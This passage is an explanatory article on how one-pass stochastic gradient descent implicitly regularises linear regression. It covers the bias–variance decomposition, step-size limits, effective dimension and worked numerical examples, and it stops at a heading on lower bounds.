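# How stochastic gradient descent regularises linear regression: bias, variance and the covariance spectrum

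## Linear regression, stochastic gradient descent and the covariance spectrum

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x by a weighted sum of the features, ⟨w, x⟩. The list of weights w is called the parameter vector, and fitting the model means choosing w from examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this one example at a time, comparing the current prediction with the observed response and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. For decades statisticians studied the method with far more examples than weights. Interest has since moved to the opposite, overparameterised case because engineers train neural networks with more parameters than examples, often with little or no penalty on large weights, and the networks still predict well on new data. Linear regression is about the simplest model in which this happens, and the cause can be seen in its formulas.

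### The problem and its excess risk

Suppose that pairs (x, y) come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. The risk of a parameter vector w is its expected squared error on a new pair, halved:

L(w) = ½ E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²].

Let w* be the vector that minimises L. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equation Hw* = E[yx], where H = E[xxᵀ] is the matrix of second moments of the features. H is the covariance matrix when the features have mean zero, and most authors call it that even when they don't. The error that remains at w*, ξ = y − ⟨w*, x⟩, is the label noise. In the simplest case ξ is independent of x with variance σ², and then no linear predictor has a risk below σ²/2.

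What matters is how far a fitted w lies above that floor. Its error on a new pair is ξ − ⟨w − w*, x⟩. Square this and take expectations: the cross term vanishes by the normal equation, which leaves the excess risk

L(w) − L(w*) = ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

So the same distance from w* can be harmless or ruinous, depending on its direction relative to H. The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, ... of H are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the eigenvalue λ_i = E[⟨v_i, x⟩²] is the average squared size of the inputs along v_i. In these coordinates the excess risk is a plain sum,

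½ Σ_i λ_i (v_iᵀ(w − w*))²,

one term per direction. As Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*, point out, one can therefore follow SGD's risk through the expected squared error along each eigenvector, and ignore how the errors in different directions correlate.

With two features, the inputs might form a long, thin cloud of points around the origin, with covariance eigenvalues λ₁ = 1 along its length and λ₂ = 0.01 across it. A weight error of 1 along the cloud adds 0.5 to the risk. The same error across it adds only 0.005, because the inputs vary little in that direction and the wrong weight usually multiplies a small number. The thin direction is also harder to learn, because examples that barely vary across the cloud carry little information about the weight there. With thousands of features, or infinitely many,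 the cloud has a few long axes and a great many short ones. The theory assumes that the eigenvalues have a finite sum, tr(H) = E[‖x‖²], so in infinite dimensions they must tend to zero.

### One pass of SGD

The gradient of the risk at w is H(w − w*), which nobody can compute without knowing the distribution. A single example supplies an estimate of it, −(y_t − ⟨w, x_t⟩)x_t, and Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression*, start from the fact that this estimate is unbiased: its expectation is the true gradient. SGD steps against it,

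w_t = w_{t−1} + γ (y_t − ⟨w_{t−1}, x_t⟩) x_t, for t = 1, ..., N,

from a starting point w₀, usually zero, with a constant step size γ. In one-pass SGD each example serves for one step only, so the number of steps equals the number of examples N. Since w_{t−1} depends only on earlier examples, every step is an unbiased step on the true risk. Later passes over the same data lose this property, because they work on the training error.

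Défossez and Bach (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, showed that the largest stable step size for stochastic gradient descent is at most 2/tr(H), whereas descent on the exact gradient is stable up to 2/λ₁. The stochastic limit depends on the total variation of the inputs, tr(H), rather than only the variation along the longest axis, λ₁, because a single long input can move the weights far.

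The last iterate w_N is a poor estimate at a constant step size. Kakade, in *SGD and Averaging*, a set of lecture notes, shows why with the smallest possible example, estimating the mean of y, where the only feature is the constant 1. The update becomes w_t − w* = (1 − γ)(w_{t−1} − w*) + γξ_t. The influence of the starting point dies out geometrically, but each step brings in fresh noise, and the expected squared error settles at γσ²/(2 − γ). With γ = ½ that is σ²/3, whether N is a hundred or a million; the ordinary sample mean achieves σ²/N. Averaging the iterates repairs most of the damage, since the fluctuations around w* largely cancel and the noise contribution falls back to order σ²/N. The standard output is therefore the average

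w̄_N = (1/N) (w₀ + w₁ + ... + w_{N−1}).

### Three other ways to fit the same data

Stack the N inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the responses in a vector **y**. Ridge regression minimises (1/N)‖Xw − **y**‖² + μ‖w‖², where the penalty μ discourages long parameter vectors. The solution has a closed form:

w = (XᵀX + NμI)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**.

Gradient descent (GD) uses all N examples at every step,

w_s = w_{s−1} − (γ/N) Xᵀ(Xw_{s−1} − **y**), with w₀ = 0,

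and the statistician chooses when to stop. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector that fits every training example exactly. When there are at least as many parameters as examples and the inputs are linearly independent, it is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**y**.

Ridge regression tends to the minimum-norm interpolator as μ falls to zero, and so does GD as the number of steps grows. GD does so because every step adds a combination of training inputs to w, so w stays in their span, and the only vector in that span that fits all the data is the shortest one that does. This interpolator also fits the noise, but *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterises the covariances for which it still predicts almost optimally.

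One-pass SGD uses each example only once, so it cannot drive the training error to zero through repeated passes over the data. It also takes little computation. In the kernel setting, where the features are functions and the vectors may be infinite-dimensional, *Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (Kahalé, 2026) reports that SGD takes order N² time and order N memory, compared with N³ and N² for the standard ridge algorithm.

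### How the number of steps acts as a penalty

SGD has no μ, yet it holds back along some directions much as ridge regression does. This is implicit regularisation: a limit on the fitted model that comes from the algorithm itself. The mechanism shows most clearly without noise. Replace the single-example gradient by the true one, H(w − w*). Then each step multiplies the error along v_i by 1 − γλ_i. Starting from zero, after N steps the weight along v_i has reached the fraction

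1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N

of its target value. Call this the share learned. If λ_i is well above 1/(γN), the power is negligible and the share is close to 1. If λ_i is well below 1/(γN), the share is about γλ_iN, close to 0. No one has told the algorithm which directions to neglect. It has simply not had time for those with small eigenvalues.

For ridge regression on the true risk with penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², Kahalé gives the minimiser as (H + μI)⁻¹Hw*, which recovers a share λ_i/(λ_i + μ) of w* along v_i. Like SGD's share, this is near 1 for eigenvalues well above μ and near 0 for those well below. The natural match is μ = 1/(γN), and *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats 1/(γN) as SGD's effective regularisation. The table compares the shares for γ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, with μ = 1/(γN) = 0.01. Its third column averages the share over the iterates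 w₀ to w_{N−1}, as the standard output does.

| Eigenvalue λ | Share after N steps | Share in the averaged output | Ridge share, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99996 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

All three filters change from suppressing directions to fitting them around the same eigenvalue. They differ most at the largest eigenvalues. After N steps, plain descent has learned almost all of the target in the direction with λ = 0.1, while ridge regression leaves 9 per cent unlearned. Averaging leaves 10 per cent because the mean includes the early, half-trained iterates.

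Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the analogy with a penalty exact for GD. They proved that every GD iterate is itself the solution of a penalised least-squares problem, one with a separate penalty for each eigenvector of the sample covariance XᵀX/N. Carried over to H, the penalty on a direction with eigenvalue λ after N steps is

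λ / ((1 − γλ)^(−N) − 1).

This equivalent ridge penalty is almost exactly 1/(γN) for tiny eigenvalues and close to zero for large ones. With the numbers in the table, it is 0.0095 at λ = 0.001 and about 0.000004 at λ = 0.1. Gradient descent thus behaves like a ridge regression that puts almost no penalty on the well-measured directions. No matching of μ to training time makes the two filters coincide, but they stay close enough for Ali and colleagues to prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the expected squared distance of gradient descent from the true parameters is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge solution, whatever the features.

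Real SGD follows noisy gradients, so the share describes its average path but not the scatter around it. The same filter still appears in the bound on the effect of label noise in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021), where each direction contributes noise in proportion to the square of its share. Directions that SGD has hardly begun to learn therefore add very little noise, which is why a model with a vast number of weights need not overfit.

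### The classical rate, and where it stops

In the older theory, the excess risk of SGD depends on the number of parameters, d. Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, proved that averaged SGD is asymptotically as good as the best statistical estimator. With d fixed and N growing without limit, its excess risk approaches dσ²/(2N), or dσ²/N if the risk is defined without the factor ½. From N examples one can estimate the weight along v_i with a variance of about σ²/(λ_iN), which is large when λ_i is small. In the risk, this variance is multiplied by λ_i/2, so the eigenvalue cancels and each of the d directions contributes σ²/(2N), for a total of dσ²/(2N).

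A limit gives no guarantee at any particular N. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, supplied one. For inputs of squared length at most R² and step size γ = 1/(4R²), they proved that the excess risk of averaged SGD is at most

(2/N) (σ√d + R‖w₀ − w*‖)².

This bound improves on earlier guarantees, which either fell only as 1/√N or had the smallest eigenvalue of H in the denominator. The latter were useless for correlated features, where that eigenvalue is close to zero. The new bound does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue, and no algorithm can improve its σ²d/N term by more than a constant factor.

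The bound can still be too weak to be useful. For d = 2,000, N = 1,000 and σ² = 1, its noise part alone is 4, eight times the unavoidable risk of 0.5. If the signal ⟨w*, x⟩ is as strong as the noise, always predicting 0 has an excess risk of only 0.5, so the bound guarantees less than one gets without training. In infinite dimensions the bound is infinite. The asymptotic formula doesn't help either, since its derivation assumes that N becomes large relative to d, and Défossez and Bach cautioned that rates of this kind are optimal only in the limit of large samples.

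The flaw is in counting the full σ²/(2N) for every direction, as if SGD had learned all of them. Suppose the 2,000 eigenvalues are λ_i = i⁻² and γ = 0.1 as before. Only the first ten reach 1/(γN) = 0.01. Along the other 1,990, SGD has learned less than two thirds of the target, and along most of them almost nothing. A formula that depends only on d, σ² and N can't distinguish this problem from one with 2,000 equal eigenvalues. Bach and Moulines noted that going beyond finite dimension "would require notions similar to degrees of freedom", that is, an effective count of directions in place of d, but they did not pursue the idea.

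Dieuleveut and Bach soon treated infinite-dimensional problems whose eigenvalues decay in a prescribed way. Zou and colleagues then proved an upper bound for any eigenvalues with a finite sum, provided that the inputs satisfy a fourth-moment condition, which Gaussian data do, and that the step size is below a constant multiple of 1/tr(H). The bound replaces d with an effective dimension computed from the eigenvalues and 1/(γN). For Gaussian inputs with independent noise, they also proved a lower bound of the same form, so only constant factors remain open for the fully averaged output. *Settling the Burn-in Gap* (Zhao, Li and Gu, 2026) keeps Zou and colleagues' assumptions and their cut-off at 1/(γN), and sharpens the bounds for the variant that discards the early iterates before averaging.

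## Splitting the error of SGD into a bias process and a variance process

The error in SGD's weights after N steps comes from their initial error and from label noise during training. Because the update is linear in the weights, these two contributions separate exactly, and most of the theory consists of bounding each one on its own.

### Two processes with the same inputs

Substitute y_t = ⟨w*, x_t⟩ + ξ_t into the SGD update and subtract w* from both sides:

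w_t − w* = (I − γx_tx_tᵀ)(w_{t−1} − w*) + γξ_tx_t.

The matrix acts on whatever error is already there, and the last term adds fresh error from the label. Now imagine two copies of SGD running on the same inputs x₁, x₂, .... The bias process starts at w₀ and receives labels without noise, so its error b_t follows

b_t = (I − γx_tx_tᵀ) b_{t−1}, with b₀ = w₀ − w*.

The variance process starts at w* and receives the real labels, noise included:

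c_t = (I − γx_tx_tᵀ) c_{t−1} + γξ_tx_t, with c₀ = 0.

Adding the two lines gives the SGD update, so w_t − w* = b_t + c_t at every step for every sequence of examples, not just on average.

The excess risk is quadratic in the error, so what matters is the second-moment matrices B_t = E[b_tb_tᵀ] and C_t = E[c_tc_tᵀ]. The number v_iᵀB_tv_i, for instance, is the expected squared bias error along the eigenvector v_i. Each new example is independent of the past, which gives the recursions

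B_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) B_{t−1} (I − γxxᵀ)], with B₀ = (w₀ − w*)(w₀ − w*)ᵀ,

C_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) C_{t−1} (I − γxxᵀ)] + γ²Σ, with C₀ = 0.

Products of c_{t−1} with the new noise drop out because c_{t−1} has mean zero and doesn't depend on the new example. The matrix Σ is E[ξ²xxᵀ], which equals σ²H if the noise is independent of the inputs. If it isn't, Zou and colleagues take σ² to be the smallest number for which Σ ≼ σ²H, where A ≼ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v.

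### From two errors to one risk

Let b̄ and c̄ be the averages of b_t and c_t over the first N iterates. The error of the averaged output is b̄ + c̄, so its excess risk is

½E[b̄ᵀHb̄] + ½E[c̄ᵀHc̄] + E[b̄ᵀHc̄].

The first two terms are the bias error and the variance error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the cross term is at most 2√(bias · variance), and therefore

excess risk ≤ (√bias + √variance)².

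The right-hand side is never more than twice the plain sum, so the cross term costs a factor of two at worst.

With independent, zero-mean noise, the excess risk is exactly bias plus variance. Given the inputs, b̄ is a constant and c̄ is a weighted sum of the noises ξ_t, which have mean zero, so the cross term vanishes. It is enough that ξ has mean zero given x, which means that the average response is a linear function of x.

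When the true relation is nonlinear, the cross term can be nonzero. For example, if x is a single standard Gaussian input and y = x³, the best linear weight is w* = E[x⁴] = 3, and the residual ξ = x³ − 3x is uncorrelated with x even though x determines it completely. After one SGD step from w₀ = 0 with γ = 0.1, the bias error is 3.735, the variance error is 0.21 and the cross term is 0.18, so the excess risk is 4.125. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the excess risk is 5.72.

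*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) splits the error differently, into the excess risk of the mean weights E[w_t] and the expected fluctuation around that mean. With this split, the cross term vanishes regardless of the noise. In the cubic example, the two parts are 3.645 and 0.48, which add up to exactly 4.125. But the fluctuation combines the effect of label noise with the scatter from random inputs, whereas the two-process split separates them.

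One more step connects the averaged output to the matrices B_t and C_t. The average involves products of different iterates, such as b_t and a later b_k. Given b_t, the mean of b_k is (I − γH)^(k−t) b_t, so every such product reduces to B_t. Summing over k, Zou and colleagues obtain

bias ≤ (1/(γN²)) Σ_{t<N} tr[(I − (I − γH)^(N−t)) B_t],

and the same inequality for the variance error with C_t in place of B_t. The only slack comes from counting the terms with k = t twice, so the bound is within a factor of two of the truth. Everything now depends on how B_t and C_t evolve.

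### Why exact labels don't remove the randomness

With noise-free labels, SGD behaves on average like gradient descent on the true risk, since E[b_t] = (I − γH)^t b₀. But a single step multiplies the error by I − γx_tx_tᵀ rather than I − γH, so it can change the weights only along the input x_t, by an amount that depends on the norm of x_t.

In the earlier example, the inputs form a long, thin cloud with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. We now assume that the cloud is Gaussian and that the starting error is 1 along it and 0 across it. The true gradient would not change the second weight, which is already correct. An SGD step with γ = 0.1 changes that weight's error from 0 to −0.1x₁x₂, a random value with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Some of the error has leaked into the thin direction without any label noise. It decays slowly there, because the average error shrinks by only 0.1 per cent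 a step across the cloud, compared with 10 per cent along it. Zhao and colleagues found that leaks of this kind explain part of the gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds for the variant that discards early iterates.

To measure the effect in general, compare what the two kinds of step do to a second-moment matrix A:

E[(I − γxxᵀ)A(I − γxxᵀ)] = A − γ(HA + AH) + γ²E[xxᵀAxxᵀ],

(I − γH)A(I − γH) = A − γ(HA + AH) + γ²HAH.

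The SGD and true-gradient updates of A agree to first order in γ. The SGD update has an extra term, γ²E[(xxᵀ − H)A(xxᵀ − H)], which is positive semidefinite (non-negative along every direction). The expected squared error after a step with random inputs is therefore never lower than after a step with the true gradient.

For Gaussian inputs the fourth moment has a closed form,

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] = 2HAH + tr(HA)H,

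which Meterez and colleagues derive from Isserlis's theorem, a rule that writes fourth moments of Gaussian variables as sums of products of covariances. The number tr(HA) is twice the excess risk of the current weights. So at every step SGD takes an amount proportional to its current risk and spreads it over all directions, in proportion to their eigenvalues.

### The fourth-moment condition and the step-size limit

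Other distributions have no such formula, so Zou and colleagues assume an inequality of the same shape. For some constant α and every positive semidefinite matrix A,

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ≼ α tr(HA)H.

When A = vvᵀ, the condition along v becomes E[⟨v, x⟩⁴] ≤ α(E[⟨v, x⟩²])², which limits how heavy the tails of the inputs can be in any direction. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with α = 3, since HAH ≼ tr(HA)H. No smaller α works for them, because a Gaussian variable's fourth moment is three times its squared variance. Inputs with only one non-zero feature at a time can violate the condition.

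Earlier work on averaged SGD, by Bach and Moulines among others, assumed only the weaker inequality E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] ≼ R²H, which follows from the full condition by setting A = I, with R² = α tr(H). Zou and colleagues need only this inequality for the variance error, but their bias analysis uses the full condition.

The step-size limit comes from a feedback loop. Label noise adds at most γ²σ²H to C_t at each step. If errors shrank as they do under the true gradient, the accumulated total along v_i would be at most

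γ²σ²λ_i Σ_k (1 − γλ_i)^(2k) ≤ γσ²,

the same in every direction. But random inputs scatter this standing error and so create more. By the fourth-moment condition, an error matrix γσ²I generates at most γ²E[xxᵀ(γσ²I)xxᵀ] ≼ γα tr(H) · γ²σ²H of new error per step. That is the original label noise again, multiplied by γα tr(H). The new error accumulates and scatters in its turn, with another factor γα tr(H), and so on. The total is a geometric series, and it converges if

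γ < 1/(α tr(H)).

Its sum gives a bound that holds at every step:

C_t ≼ γσ² / (1 − γα tr(H)) · I.

For Gaussian inputs with the eigenvalues λ_i = i⁻² used earlier, tr(H) is about 1.64 and the step size limit is about 0.20. At γ = 0.1, which is safely below this limit, the feedback roughly doubles the bound.

The same limit keeps the bias process under control. Taking traces in the recursion for B_t gives

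E‖b_t‖² ≤ E‖b_{t−1}‖² − γ(2 − γα tr(H)) tr(HB_{t−1}),

so the expected squared length of the bias error falls at every step. This second argument would work up to 2/(α tr(H)), twice the stated limit. The stricter limit is a convenience of the proof, and SGD doesn't diverge as soon as γ crosses it.

### A single Gaussian feature

With one feature, x is Gaussian with variance λ and the matrices become numbers. Let the noise be independent of x and write m_t = E[(w_t − w*)²]. Since E[x⁴] = 3λ²,

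m_t = (1 − 2γλ + 3γ²λ²) m_{t−1} + γ²σ²λ.

Setting m_t = m_{t−1} gives the stationary value γσ²/(2 − 3γλ), and the excess risk is λ/2 times that. The denominator reaches zero at γ = 2/(3λ), so SGD becomes unstable here at twice the limit of 1/(3λ) from the general theory.

The table shows the case γ = 0.1, λ = 1 and σ² = 1, with a starting error of 1. The last column gives the risk when descent uses the true gradient.

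| Step | Bias error | Variance error | Excess risk of SGD | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.215 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.025 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.00004 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.00001 |

The bias error falls by 17 per cent a step, slightly slower than the 19 per cent it would fall with the true gradient, because the inputs are random. By step 50 it is close to zero. The variance error has risen to 0.029σ² by then, and it stays there however many more examples arrive. In Kakade's example of estimating a mean, where the feature was a constant, the corresponding level would be 0.026σ². The difference is due to the randomness of the inputs.

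Halving the step size lowers the floor to 0.0135σ² but also roughly halves the speed at which the bias error disappears. No constant γ removes the floor, so removing it requires either shrinking γ over time or averaging the iterates. At the original step size, the correlation between c_t and c_{t+k} is 0.9^k, so iterates a few dozen steps apart are nearly independent. The variance error of the averaged output is about 0.56σ²/N for large N, close to the ideal σ²/(2N). With N = 1,000, this is about one fiftieth of the floor at the same step size.

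### From the stationary limit to a finite number of steps

In *A Markov Chain Theory Approach to Characterizing the Minimax Optimality*, Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2017) treated constant-step SGD as a random process that settles into a stationary distribution. When the process starts at w*, its second moment C_t increases towards a limit C_∞. They therefore bounded every C_t by C_∞ and proved that the variance error of the average is at most tr(C_∞)/(γN).

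To bound C_∞ they first summed the feedback series above. Then they put that crude bound back into the fourth-moment term of the equation for C_∞ and solved the equation again, which halves the result. For independent noise in d dimensions, the variance error is at most

dσ² / (2N(1 − γR²)).

This bound is the classical dσ²/(2N) multiplied by an explicit factor that depends on the step size, and it holds for any N. In the one-feature example the bound is 0.71σ²/N, so it is only moderately loose.

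The method was designed for a fixed, small d. Every dimension contributes fully to its variance bound, as in the classical rate, and its bias bound shrinks as exp(−γλ_dt), where λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue. With 2,000 eigenvalues λ_i = i⁻² and γ = 0.1, that factor would take 40 million steps to fall to 1/e. SGD's actual risk drops far sooner, because errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues contribute little to it.

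Zou and colleagues kept the recursions but stopped them at step t instead of letting them run to infinity. They also put a crude bound back into the fourth-moment term, and then solved the recursion for finite t:

C_t ≼ γσ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (I − (I − γH)^t).

Along v_i, the new factor is 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^t, the share learned after t steps. Summing over directions gives the final variance bound, in which an effective dimension replaces d.

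The bias process needed a further idea. B_t shrinks over time, so its long-run limit says nothing useful about its earlier values. The running sum S_t = B₀ + ... + B_{t−1} does grow, however, and it satisfies

S_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) S_{t−1} (I − γxxᵀ)] + B₀.

This is the recursion for C_t with B₀ in place of γ²Σ, and the same technique applies. The resulting bound has two parts. The first is the error that would remain if every step used the true gradient. The second is the error caused by randomness in the sampled inputs. This second part has the same form as accumulated label noise, so the final risk bound groups it with the variance.

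Later papers apply the recursions to other versions of SGD. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (2021) applies them to a schedule that halves the step size from one phase to the next, where each phase starts from the previous phase's final B_t. *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (2026) uses B_t and C_t for a method with momentum, which adds part of each step to the next.

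### A shorter route through the diagonal

All this involves inequalities between matrices and between operators that act on matrices. Meterez and colleagues noticed that for Gaussian inputs and independent noise most of it is unnecessary. Let m_{t,i} be the expected squared error of w_t along v_i. Put the Gaussian formula for the fourth moment into the recursion, and read off the diagonal in the eigenvector basis:

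m_{t,i} = (1 − 2γλ_i + 2γ²λ_i²) m_{t−1,i} + γ²λ_i Σ_j λ_j m_{t−1,j} + γ²σ²λ_i.

Neither the right-hand side nor the excess risk depends on the off-diagonal entries, so we can track the d diagonal entries instead of the full d × d matrix. These entries are coupled only through the current risk.

Collect these numbers in a vector m_t, the eigenvalues in a vector λ, and the coefficients in a matrix A with non-negative entries. Then m_t = Am_{t−1} + γ²σ²λ, and unrolling the recursion gives

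m_t = A^t m₀ + γ²σ² (I + A + ... + A^(t−1)) λ.

The first term is the bias process and the second is the variance process. A standard formula for inverting a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one term then bounds the whole noise sum in one line, where earlier proofs needed an infinite series of operators. Entry-by-entry inequalities replace the matrix ordering. For Gaussian inputs, the constant α is 2 here instead of 3, because Meterez and colleagues measure the fourth moment relative to HAH. Their step-size limit is 1/(λ₁ + α tr(H)), which for a single feature is again 1/(3λ).

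The recursion is also easy to solve for its stationary point. Write κ = ½Σ_i γλ_i/(1 − γλ_i). As long as γλ₁ < 1 and κ < 1, the excess risk of the last iterate settles at

(σ²/2) · κ/(1 − κ).

For the 2,000 eigenvalues i⁻² and γ = 0.1, this is 0.048σ². Here κ reaches 1 only at γ ≈ 0.61, so the general limit of 0.20 is about a third of what this problem allows.

The analysis extends easily to mini-batches. If each step averages the gradients of b fresh examples, Meterez and colleagues show that both the label noise and the scatter from random inputs shrink in proportion to 1/b. A batch of ten lowers the floor in the one-feature example from 0.029σ² to 0.0027σ², but uses ten times as many examples per step. As b grows, the step-size limit rises from the order of 1/tr(H) towards 1/λ₁, the scale of the limit for full-gradient descent.

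The shorter proof gives essentially the same upper bounds as the longer one. Meterez and colleagues themselves note that the bound isn't sharp when SGD discards its early iterates. Zhao and colleagues have since closed that gap using operators, under an added limit on how strongly scattered error can feed back on itself.

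## Variance: how many directions absorb label noise

The variance error of the averaged output obeys the inequality

variance ≤ (1/(γN²)) Σ_{t<N} tr[(I − (I − γH)^(N−t)) C_t],

where C_t is the second-moment matrix of the noise-driven error after t steps. It remains to insert a bound on C_t and add up the directions.

### From a bound on C_t to a sum over directions

The crude bound from the feedback series, C_t ≼ γσ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · I, holds at every step. Inserted directly, it gives

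variance ≤ 1/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (σ²/N) Σ_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N),

so each direction counts in proportion to the share learned after N steps. The sum is finite even with infinitely many features, since the share is at most γNλ_i and the eigenvalues have a finite sum. But it charges too much for directions that SGD has barely begun to learn. Suppose that a million of the eigenvalues equal 10⁻⁶, with γ = 0.1 and N = 1,000. Each share is about 0.0001, and together these directions count as 100 fully learned ones. More data doesn't help for a long time. The count grows in proportion to N, so the contribution to the bound stays near 0.1σ² until N approaches ten million.

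The trouble is that the crude bound assigns to every direction the noise level of an infinitely long run, while along a small eigenvalue the noise builds up slowly from zero. The refined bound of Zou and colleagues takes this into account. With the crude bound only inside the fourth-moment term, scatter and fresh label noise together add at most γ²σ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · H per step. Everything else in the recursion shrinks the error as the true gradient would, so

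C_t ≼ γ²σ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · Σ_{k<t} (I − γH)^(2k) H ≼ γσ²/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (I − (I − γH)^t).

The last step replaces the exponent 2k by k, which loses up to a factor of two along the large eigenvalues.

With this bound on C_t, each direction contributes a product of two shares:

variance ≤ 1/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (σ²/N²) Σ_i Σ_{t<N} (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^(N−t)) (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^t).

The factor with exponent t measures how much noise has built up by step t, and the factor with exponent N − t measures how strongly that noise persists in the later iterates that enter the average. Neither exceeds the share after N steps, and therefore

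variance ≤ 1/(1 − γα tr(H)) · (σ²/N) Σ_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N)².

The square is the only new part, and it greatly reduces the contribution of a long tail. Together, the million small eigenvalues now count as 0.01 of a direction instead of 100.

### The effective dimension

The share 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N is at most 1 and also at most γNλ_i. The first limit is the smaller one for the k* eigenvalues that reach 1/(γN), and the second for all the others. Splitting the sum at k* gives

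variance ≤ 1/(1 − γα tr(H)) · σ² (k*/N + Nγ² Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²).

The bracket equals D/N, where

D = k* + (γN)² Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²

is the effective dimension.

Each head direction adds σ²/N to the variance bound, however large its eigenvalue. In ordinary regression, all directions also contribute equally, but the exact contribution of each is σ²/(2N). The bound has an extra factor of two because the proof is loose.

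A tail direction adds (γNλ_i)²σ²/N to the variance. If its eigenvalue is a tenth of the cut-off, it adds a hundredth as much as a head direction. The inputs hardly vary along v_i, so label noise hardly moves the weight in that direction, which accounts for one factor of λ_i. An error in that weight also hardly changes the predictions, which accounts for the other.

A direction's contribution to D doesn't jump at the cut-off 1/(γN), since (γNλ_i)² approaches 1 as λ_i approaches the cut-off from below. If all the eigenvalues lay just under the cut-off, k* would be zero but D would still be close to the number of features. Zou and colleagues use "effective dimension" for k* alone, and *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025), which analyses averages that favour recent iterates, also uses the term for its cut-offs. Wu and colleagues instead combine the head and the tail into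 a single number, as D does here.

For every spectrum, the effective dimension D is below N/α, no matter how many features the model has. Each direction adds at most γNλ_i to D, so D ≤ γN tr(H), and the bound requires γ < 1/(α tr(H)). For Gaussian inputs, α = 3, so D is below N/3.

For most spectra, D is far below this ceiling. In the earlier case of 2,000 eigenvalues i⁻² with γ = 0.1, N = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the effective dimension is 12.9. For Gaussian inputs, the new variance bound is then 0.025, compared with 4 for the noise part of Bach and Moulines's guarantee.

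### What a smaller step size changes

The step size enters D only through the product γN. With N fixed, a smaller γ raises the cut-off 1/(γN). Directions whose eigenvalues remain above the cut-off still count as 1, and those whose eigenvalues now fall below it move from the head to the tail. The contribution of each direction already in the tail is proportional to γ², so a tenfold cut in γ reduces it a hundredfold.

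The step size controls how many directions absorb label noise until N exceeds 1/(γλ_d). Beyond that point, every direction belongs to the head, so D equals d and no longer depends on the step size. For the 2,000 eigenvalues i⁻², this again takes 40 million examples. This is consistent with Défossez and Bach's finding that the variance of averaged SGD falls as 1/N independently of γ, because they assumed a smallest eigenvalue above zero and studied large N.

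A smaller step also reduces the prefactor 1/(1 − γα tr(H)), because the scatter from random inputs feeds back less, but it also slows learning. Wu and colleagues note that raising 1/(γN) tends to lower the variance error and increase the bias error.

### A worked example

Let the inputs be Gaussian with covariance eigenvalues λ_i = i⁻² for i = 1, 2, 3, ..., so that tr(H) = π²/6 ≈ 1.645. Let N = 10,000 and γ = 1/(6 tr(H)) = 1/π² ≈ 0.1013, which is half the theoretical limit for Gaussian inputs.

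Here γN = 1,013, so the cut-off is 1/1,013 ≈ 0.00099. The 31st eigenvalue, 1/961, is above the cut-off and the 32nd, 1/1,024, is just below it, so k* = 31. The tail sum of i⁻⁴ over i > 31 is about 1.066 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying it by 1,013² gives 10.9.

Most of that comes from directions close to the cut-off. The 32nd counts as 0.98 of a head direction, the 50th as 0.16 and the 100th as 0.01. The infinitely many directions beyond the 100th together count as about a third of one head direction.

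The effective dimension is therefore 41.9, and the variance scale σ²D/N is 0.0042σ². With α = 3 the prefactor is 2, so the variance error is at most 0.0084σ². This is under 2 per cent of the unavoidable risk σ²/2, even though the model has infinitely many weights and no penalty.

Cutting the step size tenfold, to 0.0101, while keeping N at 10,000 raises the cut-off to 0.0099, just below the tenth eigenvalue, so k* falls to 10. The table shows how much each group of directions contributes to D.

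| Directions | Eigenvalues | Contribution at γ = 0.101 | Contribution at γ = 0.0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 31 | 0.0083 to 0.0010 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 32 onwards | below 0.0010 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| Effective dimension | | 41.9 | 12.9 |

The variance scale falls to 0.0013σ². The first ten directions contribute as much variance as before, and almost all of the reduction comes from the others. The prefactor also drops from 2 to 1.05, so the upper bound becomes 0.0014σ², about a sixth of its earlier value. But SGD now learns much less of any signal along directions 11 to 31.

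### The lower bound and its constants

An upper bound alone could be pessimistic. Zou and colleagues therefore proved a bound in the other direction, for Gaussian noise independent of the inputs, N ≥ 500 and γ < 1/λ₁:

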